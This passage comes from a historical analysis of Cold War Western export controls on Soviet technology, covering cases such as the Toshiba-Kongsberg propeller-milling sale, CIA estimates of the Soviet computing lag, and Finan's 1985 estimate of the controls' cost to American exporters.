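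In late 1983 Richard Müller's firms in South Africa and West Germany bought seven large VAX computers from the American company Digital Equipment. Soviet engineers wanted them for designing chips. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on the way, but some got through. An earlier smuggling operation, the Bruchhausen case of 1977 to 1980, had supplied the Soviet Union with semiconductor equipment. Galeev and Sastry write that the two cases directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design. That may be true of the Bruchhausen equipment, but it is harder to believe of the VAX computers, since much of that shipment never arrived.

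American officials identified more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that took part in diversions. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the Soviet Union acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, some of it legally. Its illegal purchases in one year in the early 1970s included 30 machines for growing silicon crystals and 99 furnaces for treating silicon wafers.

Before 1980, Western governments did not control electronics-grade silicon, and Soviet buyers openly bought hundreds of tons of it, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After the controls began, they kept buying it through middlemen. Comparing the tonnage before and after would roughly show what the controls achieved, but the Pentagon published no figure for the later years.

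Customs officers had little chance of stopping a competent smuggler. Goods in transit often passed through bonded warehouses and free zones, where officers were reluctant to open a crate without strong evidence. Even when they did open one, they needed technical training to recognise that a machine did not match its papers. The Soviet side ran almost no risk. It paid by letter of credit once a deal was in place and left the middleman to arrange the front companies, the shipping and sometimes the installation.

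### Suppliers outside CoCom

Some purchases broke no export rules. By the 1980s, neutral European countries were no longer the only suppliers outside CoCom, because some Asian countries also made goods on its control list. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) reports the clearest example, from the end of the decade: the Soviet Union could legally buy personal computers made entirely in Taiwan or South Korea if they had no controlled American parts. CoCom did not lift its own restrictions on most personal computers until 1990.

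The controls could hardly have caused any delay for those machines, yet Western officials went on enforcing them. An American customs officer stationed abroad told the National Academies panel that "we spend most of our time chasing after PCs." But buying from outside suppliers worked best for goods at the lower end of the list, and nobody in Taiwan was selling a machine that could cut a submarine propeller.

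### Toshiba and Kongsberg

That machine came from Japan through an illegal sale. According to Wrubel, a spy ring led by John Walker, who sold American navy secrets to the KGB, had alerted Moscow that the Americans could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Smoother and more precisely shaped blades make less noise, so Soviet officials looked in the West for machines that could cut them.

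Early in 1980 Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki went to Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics group Toshiba owned just over half the shares. Toshiba Machine had turned down Soviet requests before, but according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* it reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling the Soviet Union similar equipment in breach of CoCom rules. C. Itoh, one of Japan's largest trading houses, brokered the deal.

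King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes two orders. The first, dated April 1981, was for four milling machines at a cost of $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers 30 feet across, with a computer guiding the cutting along nine axes at once. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and software. The second, in April 1983, added four five-axis machines for $10.7 million.

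CoCom banned the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was selling a simpler two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad, and Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controls were for that simpler model. Both ministries approved. The machines went to a Leningrad shipyard, where the first two were in place by December 1983 and the second batch was running by late 1984. Computer specialists set up the controls on site, and the contract included a five-year service agreement. The sale was a clear example of what Bucy's task force wanted to prevent, because the buyers got both the keystone machines and continuing help with them.

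There are two accounts of how the secret came out. In one, a Wako Koeki employee tried to blackmail the people involved and then reported them to CoCom in Paris. In the other, American defence officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and worked backwards to find the cause. Both may be true. The affair became a public scandal in 1987.

Toshiba Machine's explanation about the French was convenient for the company, but it has some support. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union* reported that American investigators were looking into sales of heavy milling equipment to the Soviet Union by the French firm Forest Line, formerly Ratier-Forest. The French government defended the sales that had influenced Toshiba Machine by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits, that détente had been in fashion, and that CoCom did not work very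 well anyway.

Norwegian police then found that the practice was older and more widespread than anybody had admitted. The Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* reports that, according to the police, 140 of Kongsberg's computerised milling controls reached the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1984. Most had gone first to companies in other European countries, which fitted them to their own milling machines and exported them. The trade was therefore already several years old when Toshiba Machine joined it. It remains unclear whether the French machines could have cut equally quiet propellers. If they could, the Japanese sale changed much less than Washington believed.

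Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which may have cost it over $100 million, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. Police arrested several employees. The president of Toshiba Machine resigned, followed by two executives of the parent company. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager.

A member of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in public, and others called for a ban on Toshiba imports. The Reagan administration said the sale had done damage, but argued that the problem went well beyond the two firms Congress wanted to punish (Reagan Library, 1987). A 1988 trade law shut companies convicted of such sales out of the American market for two to five years, and the government stopped buying some Toshiba products. Galeev and Sastry describe the measure as a full import ban, but King's College London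 mentions only calls for one. Galeev and Sastry also suggest that fear of Japanese competition made the response harsher, which would help explain why the Bruchhausen and VAX cases caused so much less anger in Washington. But losing the ability to follow Soviet submarines easily was also more alarming than losing computers for designing chips.

Estimates of the damage to the American navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to be of much use. The machines were probably one reason Soviet submarines became quieter, but not the only one. Some people claimed the machines had made them twenty times quieter, but the GRU had also obtained a Western instrument for analysing sound, which Soviet engineers used for the same purpose.

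### One request in three

According to the Farewell papers, Soviet collectors fully met more than 3,500 of the commission's requests from 1976 to 1980, and the commission expected them to meet more than 5,000 in the next five years. Soviet officials estimated that about 70 percent of the items they obtained were under some form of Western export control. Each year, however, the collectors met only about a third of the requests on the list, and some of those only in part. The National Academies also put the share at half for the full five years. Both figures may be right, because an unmet request stayed on the list and could be filled later.

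The 70 percent figure is a share of successes, so it does not show how many controlled items the collectors tried and failed to get. It therefore does not prove that the controls failed, even though it was about the same in the early 1980s, when Western governments had become stricter. If tighter rules had halved all purchases, the share could have stayed the same. Judging the controls would require separate success rates for controlled and uncontrolled items, which the published figures do not give.

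The one-third figure, by contrast, can make the controls look more effective than they were. The Department of Defense took it as a strong sign that Western security measures, including export controls, were having an effect. They probably were, but a request could also go unmet because the money had run out, because the spies had other priorities, or because a company guarded its own secrets well. The list of requests was also growing by about 15 percent a year, so collectors could have filled more of them every year and still met only a third.

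The estimated price of illegal goods, at least double the market rate, is the most direct evidence that the controls cost the Soviet Union money, although part of that premium may have come from Soviet agencies bidding against each other. The programme may also have been less of a bargain than Western officials described. At half a billion roubles a year, the commission's budget would have totalled 2.5 billion over the five years to 1980, while the ministries reported saving 1.4 billion in research costs. This comparison is rough because the commission did not necessarily spend its whole budget and the reported savings left out capital costs. The ministries also had reason to exaggerate their savings.

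The National Academies panel found that controls seldom stopped a determined buyer. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979) had already described a middle position in the debate, whose supporters accepted that a communist state could eventually get anything it wanted badly enough but thought the system was working as long as it made this slow or expensive. The Farewell figures are consistent with that view, but they do not show how long the delays were. They cover what the collectors obtained, and the collectors' bosses wrote them. Soviet industry did not use all of it. Only about half the hardware and a fifth of the documents went into military research.

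The Department of Defense reported that Western documents had cut as much as two years from advanced Soviet research projects. It also reported that the basic time needed to field new weapons had stayed about the same, because Soviet designers used the Western material to build more sophisticated ones. If that is right, part of the controls' effect would have been on the quality of Soviet weapons, which measuring the gap only in years would miss.

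## 1978–1991: how far behind Soviet computing was, and how much the controls caused

In a secret March 1985 assessment, CIA analysts compared when each main type of computing equipment was first delivered. They used civilian products, but thought the results were a fair guide to general-purpose military computers too.

### The lag, product by product

A microprocessor is a computer's central processor on one chip or a small set of chips. A minicomputer was a machine small and cheap enough for one laboratory or factory department. The analysts' estimates, from information up to November 1984, were these:

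| Product | Soviet lag | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years | Several more years for production capacity and quality |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years | Output 100 to 1,000 times smaller than in the non-communist world |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years | Several more years for quality and quantity |
| Ryad mainframes | 7–8 years | About four more years for quantity, quality and value for money |
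| Large software systems | 5–10 years | An overall judgement rather than a comparison of delivery dates |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years | Bulgaria was about four years ahead of the Soviet Union |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years | The age of the IBM design that matched the bloc's best drives in 1984, so the lag in first deliveries was probably shorter |
| Supercomputers | No Soviet product | The first American delivery was in 1976 |

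Choosing which Soviet and American machines to compare took some judgement. The SM-4, one of the main Soviet minicomputers, copied a machine in the PDP-11 family from the American company Digital Equipment. It came five years after the PDP-11/40 and four years after the PDP-11/34A, and the analysts thought Soviet engineers had probably copied first one and then the other. A later model, the SM-5, trailed its likely original by only three years, so quoting that pair alone would have made the gap look smaller.

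Soviet output was also far smaller. In 1979 Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 SM machines a year by 1982. Almost 100,000 of Digital Equipment's PDP-11s were in use by the end of 1981, so at the planned rate Soviet factories would have needed almost a century to make as many.

Microprocessors were scarcer still. Western and Japanese firms shipped more than 60 million of them in 1983, while the analysts' rough guess implies Soviet output of between 60,000 and 600,000. Most Soviet designs were bit-slice, in which several simple chips share the work that one complicated chip does in the West. Bit-slice processors cost more and fail more often, but less advanced factories can make them. The analysts took the popularity of this design as a sign of how limited Soviet chipmaking was in the 1970s and early 1980s.

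Prices also suggest a Soviet lag. *A Chip in the Curtain* (1989), by Wellman, an American Marine officer, reports that an American visitor to Moscow in 1984 heard a price of $17,000 for the Agat, the Soviet version of an Apple computer, about ten times what an Apple cost. Soviet factories later gave up mass production of the Agat because of its cost and poor quality. The book also mentions estimates from 1985 that put the whole "computer gap" at 10 to 15 years. That is longer than most of the CIA's estimates for individual products, but close to the 11 to 12 years it estimated for ordinary users of Ryad mainframes after allowing for quantity and quality.

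The lag was greatest among the fastest machines. CIA analysts expected the Elbrus-2, from the Moscow institute that had designed the BESM-6, to become the first Soviet supercomputer. Wolcott's *Soviet Advanced Technology* (1993), a dissertation written with help from many Soviet designers, dates the Elbrus-2's volume production to the second half of the 1980s, about ten years after the first American supercomputer. By Wolcott's estimates, Soviet factories never delivered much more than one gigaflop (a billion arithmetic operations a second) of high-performance computing capacity a year. Cray Research, the leading American supercomputer maker, was delivering tens of gigaflops a year by the early 1990s.

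The shortage affected Soviet weapons designers less than other users. The CIA's analysts believed there were enough computers for urgent military and civilian projects that needed only a few machines. Everyone else, including the East European allies, had to wait. The analysts thought computers rarely delayed a particular weapon, except for systems that had to process huge amounts of data very quickly, such as missile defence.

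### Six judgements about the cause

*Hard Then, Harder Now* reports three of the best-known attempts to connect the lag with Western policy: one by Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control work, one by the economist Philip Hanson, and a Pentagon calculation based on the Farewell papers. The table also includes findings from the CIA in 1985 and 1986 and from the National Academies panel in 1991.

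| Who and when | What they compared | Lead or lag in years | What they said about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain, 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 | Controls contributed to the lead |
| Hanson, 1981 | Military capabilities | No figure | The embargo was "probably" an important constraint |
| CIA, March 1985 | Civilian computers | 3 to more than 10 | Soviet planning, secrecy and incentives |
| Pentagon, 1985 | Microelectronics | 10–12, falling to 4–6 | Soviet acquisitions had narrowed the lead |
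| CIA, 1986 | Chipmaking | 8–9 | Controls were "possibly" a factor |
| National Academies, 1991 | Most key technologies | At least 5–10 | Acquisitions had not narrowed the lead |

None of these is an estimate of the delay the controls caused. Mountain came closest, but his two to five years was the whole American lead. He said the controls had contributed to it, which could mean a few months or nearly all of it. If he was right about the lead, the controls could have caused at most five years of delay in electronics by 1978.

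Some of the disagreement arises only because people were measuring different things. A 1983 American intelligence estimate, which appears in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put Soviet technology for future weapons about five years behind the West in general, but up to 15 years behind in some important areas of computing. The National Academies' figure of five to ten years was an average over many fields, including computing.

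Estimates conflict on whether the West's lead was shrinking. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the lead in microelectronics by about six years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The National Academies panel, citing Defense Department and intelligence estimates, reported that the acquisition effort had not reduced the West's lead.

The CIA's list of products allows a partial check of the Pentagon's estimates. The first American microprocessor appeared in 1971, and the earliest Soviet ones on the list date from 1976, so the lag in the mid-1970s was about five years. In 1984 it was four to six. The lag in mainframes also held steady between the first and second Ryad series. The Pentagon's figure for the mid-1980s therefore looks right, but its starting figure of 10 to 12 years looks too high, at least for first products. Perhaps the larger number referred to mass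 production, where the chipmaking machinery that Soviet agencies bought and smuggled in the 1970s would have helped most. If so, the gap narrowed in the number of chips Soviet factories could make, which first-delivery dates don't measure.

The Pentagon's other statements also make the narrowing look less impressive. In the 1985 white paper, the Department of Defense predicted that the gap in microelectronics would probably widen again as chips became harder to copy. It attributed Moscow's continuing dependence on Western technology mainly to weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West, which are much the same causes the CIA gave.

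Several of these people had something at stake. Mountain ran the controls, so he had reason to think they worked. By 1985 the Pentagon was arguing for stricter enforcement, and a claim of large losses through leaks supported that argument. Crediting the controls with a lead and saying that the lead was leaking away are opposing claims, but either could justify a bigger control programme.

Defence officials who wanted money for research also had a reason to describe the lead as shrinking. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue*, from the late 1980s, the chairman of the Defense Science Board said that the technology gap had "narrowed significantly" and in some cases disappeared. In the same article, a general complained that tight budgets would make it hard to spend more on science and technology. But in the ratings of 20 military technologies that the National Academies panel published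 in 1991, the United States was ahead in 13 in 1986 and 15 in 1990, which suggests that the lead was not shrinking.

The panel was also studying what the controls cost American industry, and a finding that leaks had done little damage made it easier to recommend looser rules. But it took its estimates from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which had no obvious reason to understate the damage.

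The CIA's analysts are probably the best source on why Soviet computing lagged, because they were writing in secret for other officials and had no control programme to defend. They gave nine reasons for the lag, including quarrels between ministries, poor customer service, and the fear that computers in private hands might help people organise against the state. Export controls were not among the nine, although the CIA removed some passages before releasing the document.

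Yet the same analysts expected that Soviet buyers could narrow a particular gap, "at least temporarily", if they got complete factories or detailed manufacturing know-how from the West or Japan. This implies that withholding them had some effect. The CIA's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development* shows that the question was still open inside the government, since the agencies were reanalysing the whole issue of technology transfer for their 1985 estimate.

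### Why bought technology did so little

The main alternative to the controls as an explanation for the gap is poor absorption, meaning that Soviet industry was bad at producing, spreading and improving on technology it already had. The clearest case is the plated-wire memory plant in Yerevan, which made less than a twentieth of its rated output even though the buyers had received a complete Japanese factory.

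Part of the plant's shortfall may reflect an ambitious target, since the contract demanded a higher capacity than the Japanese plants had. Low military interest is unlikely to explain the failure. Plated-wire memory keeps its contents without power and resists radiation, and American engineers had developed it for the guidance computers of the Polaris and Poseidon missiles. The CIA's analysts expected Soviet forces to want it too. They blamed the failure on the quality of Soviet metals, which export licences could not have improved.

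Hanson found a similar pattern in chemicals, where Western firms supplied the Soviet Union with a great deal of technology and equipment. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Soviet factories did not learn from the first wave of imports how to build the next plants themselves, and they went on depending on foreign suppliers. In one case, Soviet plant managers made British exporters rewrite an operating manual so that "open valve A" became "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise."

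Even competent managers had reasons to avoid new methods. Stopping a line to learn a new process put the output quota at risk, and success brought little reward. A manager who had followed the manual exactly presumably also had a good defence if something went wrong. Western firms took similar risks when they changed their methods, but they could expect to profit if the change worked and to lose customers if they fell behind.

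Wolcott shows that advanced Soviet machines typically took more than ten years to develop, often because of problems with parts. Many critical components came from a single factory. If that factory was late, the designers could wait, ask a minister to intervene, or make the part themselves, all of which took time. Factories whose customers had no other supplier also had little incentive to maintain quality. Unreliable components badly delayed the construction and testing of the Elbrus computers.

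Trying to catch up made the delays worse, because each new machine had to be much better than the last and so needed new chips, memory, cooling and disks all at once. Each of these came from an organisation with its own plan to meet, and a delay in any one could hold up the rest. The faster Western computers improved, the bigger the improvement each Soviet machine had to make and the more likely it was to be late.

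One exception was the PS-2000, a machine that set many processors to work on the same task and became one of the most successful Soviet high-performance projects. Its designers used parts already in production, worked closely with the factory and had strong political support. They faced the same embargo as other Soviet designers, so their success suggests that Soviet engineers could do well when their suppliers were reliable.

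Software is useful evidence because export controls can do little to restrict it. CIA analysts estimated that a Soviet team would need one to four years to take apart and reproduce a Western microprocessor, whereas a novice could copy a program at once. They reported that Soviet organisations used most of the IBM system software released before 1978, but still put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind in large software systems. The causes they listed included low pay for programmers, a late start, poor tools and no way for users to report problems to suppliers. They also listed the lag in hardware, so the controls may have slowed software indirectly.

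Wolcott still gave the controls some of the blame, arguing that the security policies of both East and West forced Soviet designers to rely on weak domestic industries instead of the world market. The Bulgarian ES-2706, an add-on processor for scientific calculation, illustrates the advantage of access to that market. It was copied from an American model and built mostly with ordinary chips imported from the West. The Soviet ES-2700 was faster, but many Soviet users preferred the Bulgarian machine because it was cheaper, smaller and more reliable. Bulgarian factories had made about 400 by 1990 and exported roughly nine in ten of them to the Soviet Union.

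Better parts did help, and quickly. But CoCom also targeted Bulgaria, so if Bulgarian factories could buy those chips in quantity, CoCom did not keep the chips out of Soviet designs. The Soviet preference for domestic parts, which was part of Eastern security policy, explains at least some of the difference.

### How weak computers held back better ones

The CIA's analysts also noticed that the lag reinforced itself. Engineers use computers to lay out complicated chips and circuit boards, check the connections and test the designs before manufacture. As chips gain more components, this work needs faster computers with larger disks. Soviet engineers had started late with computer-aided design and had slow computers for it, so they could handle only simpler designs. Those designs produced slower computers for the next round of design work.

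A loop like this makes the follower's development cycle longer than the leader's, and the difference adds up:

> lag after n generations = starting lag + n × (follower's cycle − leader's cycle)

Suppose the leader brings out a new generation every four years and the follower, with weaker tools, every five. If the follower starts three years behind, it will be eight years behind after five generations, even without any new setbacks.

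Soviet mainframes do not fit this formula, since their lag held steady through two Ryad series. Copying probably breaks the loop, because a copier starts each generation from the leader's finished design, so its own slow design work matters much less.

The design loop fits the fastest machines better, because Soviet institutes continued to design those themselves. The BESM-6 had kept up with a large IBM machine in adding speed, but by the mid-1980s the Soviet Union was about a decade behind in supercomputers. The loop probably contributed to that decline, but part of it may have come from the government moving money from independent designs to Ryad.

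A second feedback loop held back Soviet chip factories. American chipmakers said high output was a major reason so few of their chips were defective. A plant with high output can quickly find which production step is causing defects. Soviet plants made far fewer chips, so they found faults more slowly, and a plant with many defects has trouble increasing its output.

Disks were also a bottleneck. Western engineers who built disks into computer systems thought faster processors would bring little benefit above about five million operations a second unless disks improved too. CIA analysts believed slow disks were already delaying work on the Elbrus-1.

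Because of these loops, refusing to sell a design tool can harm the target by more than the loss of the machine itself. The VAX computers that Richard Müller tried to smuggle in 1983 were meant for designing chips, and the CIA's analysts did not expect the first Soviet machine of that class until the end of 1985, seven years after the original. But the loops magnify domestic failures just as much. If a bad metal supplier and a refused licence both slow the design of the next machine, the loop will enlarge both effects, and we can't tell from the resulting delay which was larger.

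### How much delay the controls caused

One way to estimate how much delay the controls caused is to compare industries that faced different degrees of control. In 1986 American officials rated the Soviet Union level with the United States in seven of the 20 military technologies that the National Academies panel listed, including nuclear warheads, conventional warheads, optics and lasers as weapons. By 1990 it was ahead in conventional warheads and armour materials. No Western government would have licensed the sale of a warhead, so if access to Western technology had determined how far behind an industry was, warheads should have been among the furthest behind.

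The Soviet chemical industry still depended on foreign plants, even though Western firms had sold it so much. Soviet weapons makers had first claim on money, equipment and talented scientists. The comparison suggests that domestic priority mattered more than the strictness of the embargo.

The comparison with warheads may make the controls on computers look less effective than they were, because being cut off from world suppliers probably hurts a computer maker more than it hurts a bomb designer. Warheads change slowly, and a single government program can make most of what goes into them, while a computer combines parts from dozens of industries that were all changing fast in the West.

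Comparing countries within the Soviet bloc helps separate the embargo's effect from other causes of delay, because they all faced the same embargo. The Soviet Union announced its own 200-megabyte disk drive about ten years after IBM's. Bulgaria had started making a comparable drive, in small numbers, about four years before the Soviet announcement, or about six years after IBM. The embargo can hardly explain the Soviet Union's extra four years, unless Bulgaria could get Western help more easily. It therefore accounts for at most about six years of the delay for this product, and any follower would have needed some of those six years anyway.

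Countries with free access to American technology give a rough guide to how far Soviet computing would have lagged without an embargo, but their own lags varied. Japan began producing 256-kilobit memory chips at about the same time as the United States, so its lag in that product was negligible. France could buy most American machines, yet at the start of its computer plan the best model from its national company reached only about the middle of IBM's range. According to CIA analysts, designers in many non-communist countries also modelled their microprocessors on American ones. Under open trade, then, a country could lag by anything from almost nothing to several years, depending on how well its firms used what they bought. What is known about Soviet factories suggests that their lag would have been closer to France's than to Japan's, or longer than either.

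The time needed for copying gives another rough limit on how much of the lag the controls caused. If a Soviet team took one to four years to reproduce a microprocessor and the observed lag was four to six, the midpoints leave about two and a half years for obtaining a sample, equipping a factory and starting production. The controls made samples and equipment slower and more expensive to get, but Soviet factories would have needed some of that time anyway. The controls plausibly caused one or two years of the lag. They could have caused more if Western firms would otherwise have sold licences and taught Soviet engineers how to make the chips, because that would have shortened the copying as well.

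The before-and-after evidence is weaker but supports the same conclusion. Washington pressed its allies for tighter rules after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan at the end of 1979. In 1985 the CIA's analysts expected the American lead in the main computer technologies to grow by one to three years by 1986. They attributed this to better American chips and packaging and to poor Soviet disks and other peripherals. Even if the tighter rules had caused all of this growth, which nobody claimed, they would have added one to three years to the lead.

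The evidence best fits the controls having delayed Soviet chips, minicomputers and mainframes by zero to three years, most likely one to two. The observed lags were three to eight years, so the controls would account for perhaps a quarter of a typical lag. The delay could have been longer for disks and the fastest computers, up to about five years, because they needed precise manufacturing that was hard to acquire by smuggling. These estimates are judgements based on a few uneven comparisons, and a different reading of the Bulgarian or Japanese cases would change them by a year or so.

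The weakest assumption is that Soviet industry would have used Western technology just as badly if it had been free to buy it. The evidence for this is thin, since Yerevan was a single plant making a product that its Japanese supplier had just abandoned. The chemical industry is better evidence, because its managers had many chances to learn and mostly did not. If chipmaking had gone the same way, freer sales might only have made Soviet factories more dependent, and the delay caused by the controls could be close to zero. But years of open trade would also have brought foreign engineers, spare parts, regular updates and competing imports, which no Soviet chip factory ever had. If these had made Soviet chipmakers anything like Japan's, the controls would account for most of the four-to-six-year Soviet lag in microprocessors.

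## 1985–1991: what the controls cost American firms

Whatever delay the controls caused, they also cost American firms money, and for most of the Cold War nobody knew how much. The Commerce Department, which was supposed to promote exports as well as license them, had never studied the cost. Firms kept no records of lost sales, and customers who bought elsewhere rarely explained why. The National Academies panel that reported in 1987 therefore commissioned an estimate from William Finan, an economic consultant. His *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls* put the direct cost in 1985 at $9.3 billion and the number of lost jobs at 188,000.

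### How Finan reached $9.3 billion

| Component | Billions of dollars, 1985 | How Finan calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sales to Western countries | 5.9 | A loss rate from one industry, extended to other exports |
| Lost sales to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 | A tenth of the licence-free goods that Western Europe and Japan sold there |
| Administration | 0.5 | A survey of exporters |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 | The usual research share of the lost revenue |
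| Refused licences | 0.5 | The value of applications refused that year |
| Lost profits | 0.5 | The usual profit on the lost sales |
| Total | 9.3 | |

Finan compared the controls with an imagined system in which every CoCom member applied the same rules, rather than with free trade, so most of his total is the cost of the United States being stricter than its allies. The refused licences do not fit this comparison well, because a shared system would have refused some of those sales too.

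The total also includes some dollars twice. Firms' research spending and profits both come out of sales revenue, so adding them to lost sales inflates the sum. The overlap is a little under $1 billion, because part of the research and profit figures relates to sales by American-owned companies abroad, which the sales figures leave out. In January 1987, the Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports* reported the whole $9.3 billion as lost sales, which were actually $7.3 billion of it.

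The jobs figure came from multiplying that $7.3 billion by 25,800 jobs per billion dollars of exports. It estimates how many jobs the missing exports would have supported, which is different from how many people were out of work because of the controls, since some would have found other jobs.

The estimate for the Soviet bloc rests mostly on an assumption about how much American firms could have sold there. Western Europe and Japan sold the bloc about $16 billion of manufactured goods in 1985, while American firms sold well under $1 billion. Finan estimated that $14.4 billion of the European and Japanese sales needed no licence, and assumed that American firms could have won a tenth of them, half their usual share of world trade. Had he counted only licensed goods, the estimated loss would have been about $0.1 billion. He included goods that needed no licence because American firms needed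 licences for spare parts and training, which discouraged customers from buying even their uncontrolled machines. He accepted that geography and old business ties explained part of Europe's advantage.

### From laboratory instruments to all licensed trade

The estimate of the largest component, $5.9 billion, started from analytic instruments, which laboratories use to find out what a sample contains. Many of these instruments needed an export licence because they contained a microprocessor. In April 1984 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on about half the categories. Around the end of the year it reimposed most of them, following new CoCom rules on computing equipment. This was a rare chance to see how exports changed as controls were lifted and reimposed.

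Merrill's *Operation and Effects of U.S. Export Licensing for National Security Purposes* describes how Finan's firm used this episode to estimate the controls' effect on exports. The firm analyzed 30 quarters of exports to CoCom countries other than Canada, from 1978 to 1985, adjusting for exchange rates, prices and industrial production abroad. By the third quarter of 1984, exports were about 7 percent higher than they would have been under the old rules. By the third quarter of 1985, they were 12 percent lower than if the controls had not returned.

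Both estimates are uncertain. An estimate is usually expected to be at least about twice its standard error, a measure of how far it might be off by chance. The ratio was 1.33 for the loosening and 1.82 for the tightening. Merrill reports both as statistically significant, but that relies on a looser test that assumes the direction of the effect in advance. Under the more common test, the figures for the tightening are compatible with anything from no loss to a loss of about a quarter. Those figures also come from only two quarters of data. If some laboratories rushed orders through in 1984 while the rules were loose, part of the later fall happened because those orders had already been placed.

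Finan settled on 10 percent, near the middle of the two figures, and adjusted it for different kinds of exports. American firms exported about $62 billion of manufactured goods under licence in 1985, roughly 40 percent of their manufactured exports. About $3 billion of this went to the Soviet bloc and China. Another $33 billion went to Western countries under individual licences, which cover a single sale. He applied 10 percent to exports to CoCom countries and up to 12.6 percent to the others, where he judged that the rules hurt more, and got $3.8 billion. The remaining $26 billion moved under bulk licences, which allow many shipments to approved customers. Exporters found these less burdensome, so he halved the rate and got $1.5 billion. He then applied a tenth of the rate to another $62 billion of exports that needed no licence but belonged to the same product groups, and got $0.6 billion.

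The half and the tenth were judgements based on interviews and questionnaires. The idea behind the tenth was that controls on some goods put buyers off others. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, supports this idea. It finds that firms affected by the American restrictions of 2014 on exports to Russia also exported less of their other products, and less to other countries. It does not show how large the effect was in 1985.

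If Finan had used 7 percent or 12 percent instead of 10, the estimated loss in trade with Western countries would have been about $4.1 billion or $7.1 billion. Treating one industry as typical of all is a bigger risk. Finan saw no clear reason to think analytic instruments were an extreme case, but foreign firms were strong in that field. German and Japanese companies held two-thirds of the world market for one important type, which American firms had pioneered. Tables in the National Academies report show that civilian aircraft and engines made up almost a quarter of the value of individual licences, and an airline choosing a jet may not react to licensing rules as a laboratory choosing a spectrometer does. Computing equipment made up another 52 percent, but the category included almost anything with a microprocessor, and officials approved $26.1 billion of it in a year when the country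 exported $15 billion of computers.

Finan meant his total to be conservative. It excludes services, foreign products containing American parts, the cost of storing goods while waiting for a licence, and small firms that never tried to export because the rules were too complicated. It also excludes all effects after the first year, such as later sales lost when a customer leaves and does not come back. That omission could matter more than all the others in aircraft, where the industry's rule of thumb was that each plane sold would lead to at least three more sales to the same airline.

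### Why most of the loss was in trade with friends

Most of the sales that American firms lost were in the West because most of their trade was there. About 97 percent of the goods that they and their foreign affiliates sold under licence went to Western countries, so even a modest rate of loss there outweighed any possible loss in the small Eastern market. Controls aimed at the Soviet Union reduced sales in the West because a French or Japanese buyer could often get the same goods from a supplier with simpler rules.

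The United States was the only CoCom member to control re-exports. A foreign firm needed American permission to resell an American product in another country, to export its own product if it contained American parts, and sometimes to export a product made with American technology. The rule mainly affected American-owned companies. Their foreign affiliates filed about 90 percent of re-export applications by value, although American parent companies sent less than half their exports to affiliates. Independent foreign firms evidently did not know about the rule or ignored it, and most CoCom governments refused to help enforce it. American subsidiaries in Europe that obeyed the rule therefore had paperwork that their local competitors avoided.

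In May 1985 the Commerce Department tightened the bulk licences as well. Foreign distributors now had to screen their customers, keep records and open them to American inspectors. Merrill surveyed licence holders a year later and found that 1,175 of their 3,686 approved foreign customers had dropped off the licences. Half left for unrelated reasons, such as lack of business, but 40 percent left because of the expense or because they refused to comply. The immediate damage was small, about $450 million over three years if the sample was typical. Most of the customers who left were minor, and many went on buying under other licences. Compliance costs for licence holders rose more than fivefold, to about $100 million a year.

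American licences were also slow. The Commerce Department reported an average of 27 days between recording an application and issuing a decision. Exporters counted from the day they posted the form to the day they had an answer, which averaged 54 days. The Japanese trade ministry discussed sales with exporters beforehand and usually replied in two or three days. Unpredictable delays mattered more than the average, since about one American application in 20 took more than 100 days.

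In the worst case the panel described, an American company applied in March 1983 to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. It received the licence in November 1985, after 910 days. The spectrometer needed a licence only because it contained microprocessors and 30-megabyte disk drives of kinds that factories in several countries were making by the million. While the company waited, a German competitor sold several similar systems to customers in the Eastern bloc.

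Small firms had the most trouble. Their applications to sell to Western countries took 46 days on average, compared with 35 for large firms, and officials were two and a half times as likely to refuse them. Large firms could also spread the cost of a licensing department over more sales, and they used bulk licences more.

Of 170 exporters who answered the panel's survey, 52 percent said they had lost sales in the past year mainly because of the controls, and 38 percent had customers who said they preferred non-American suppliers. Nearly all of these firms used export licences or had done so recently, so they probably had more complaints about the system than the average exporter. But European companies also repeatedly told the panel that they were switching suppliers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Delays were one reason, but their main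 worry was reliability. A few years earlier the US government had tried to control oil and gas equipment over its allies' strong objections, and European companies did not want to depend on a supplier whose government might do that again.

### The least sensitive goods

Finan also sorted goods by military sensitivity to see which suffered most, using the limits already in CoCom and American rules. The categories ranged from items that any CoCom member could sell to the Soviet bloc on its own authority to items too sensitive for a bulk licence. He then scored the economic damage from 0 to 5, based on interviews and his own judgement, and weighted the scores by the amount of trade.

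| Military sensitivity | Economic damage (0–5) |
|---|---|
| Low | 2.8 |
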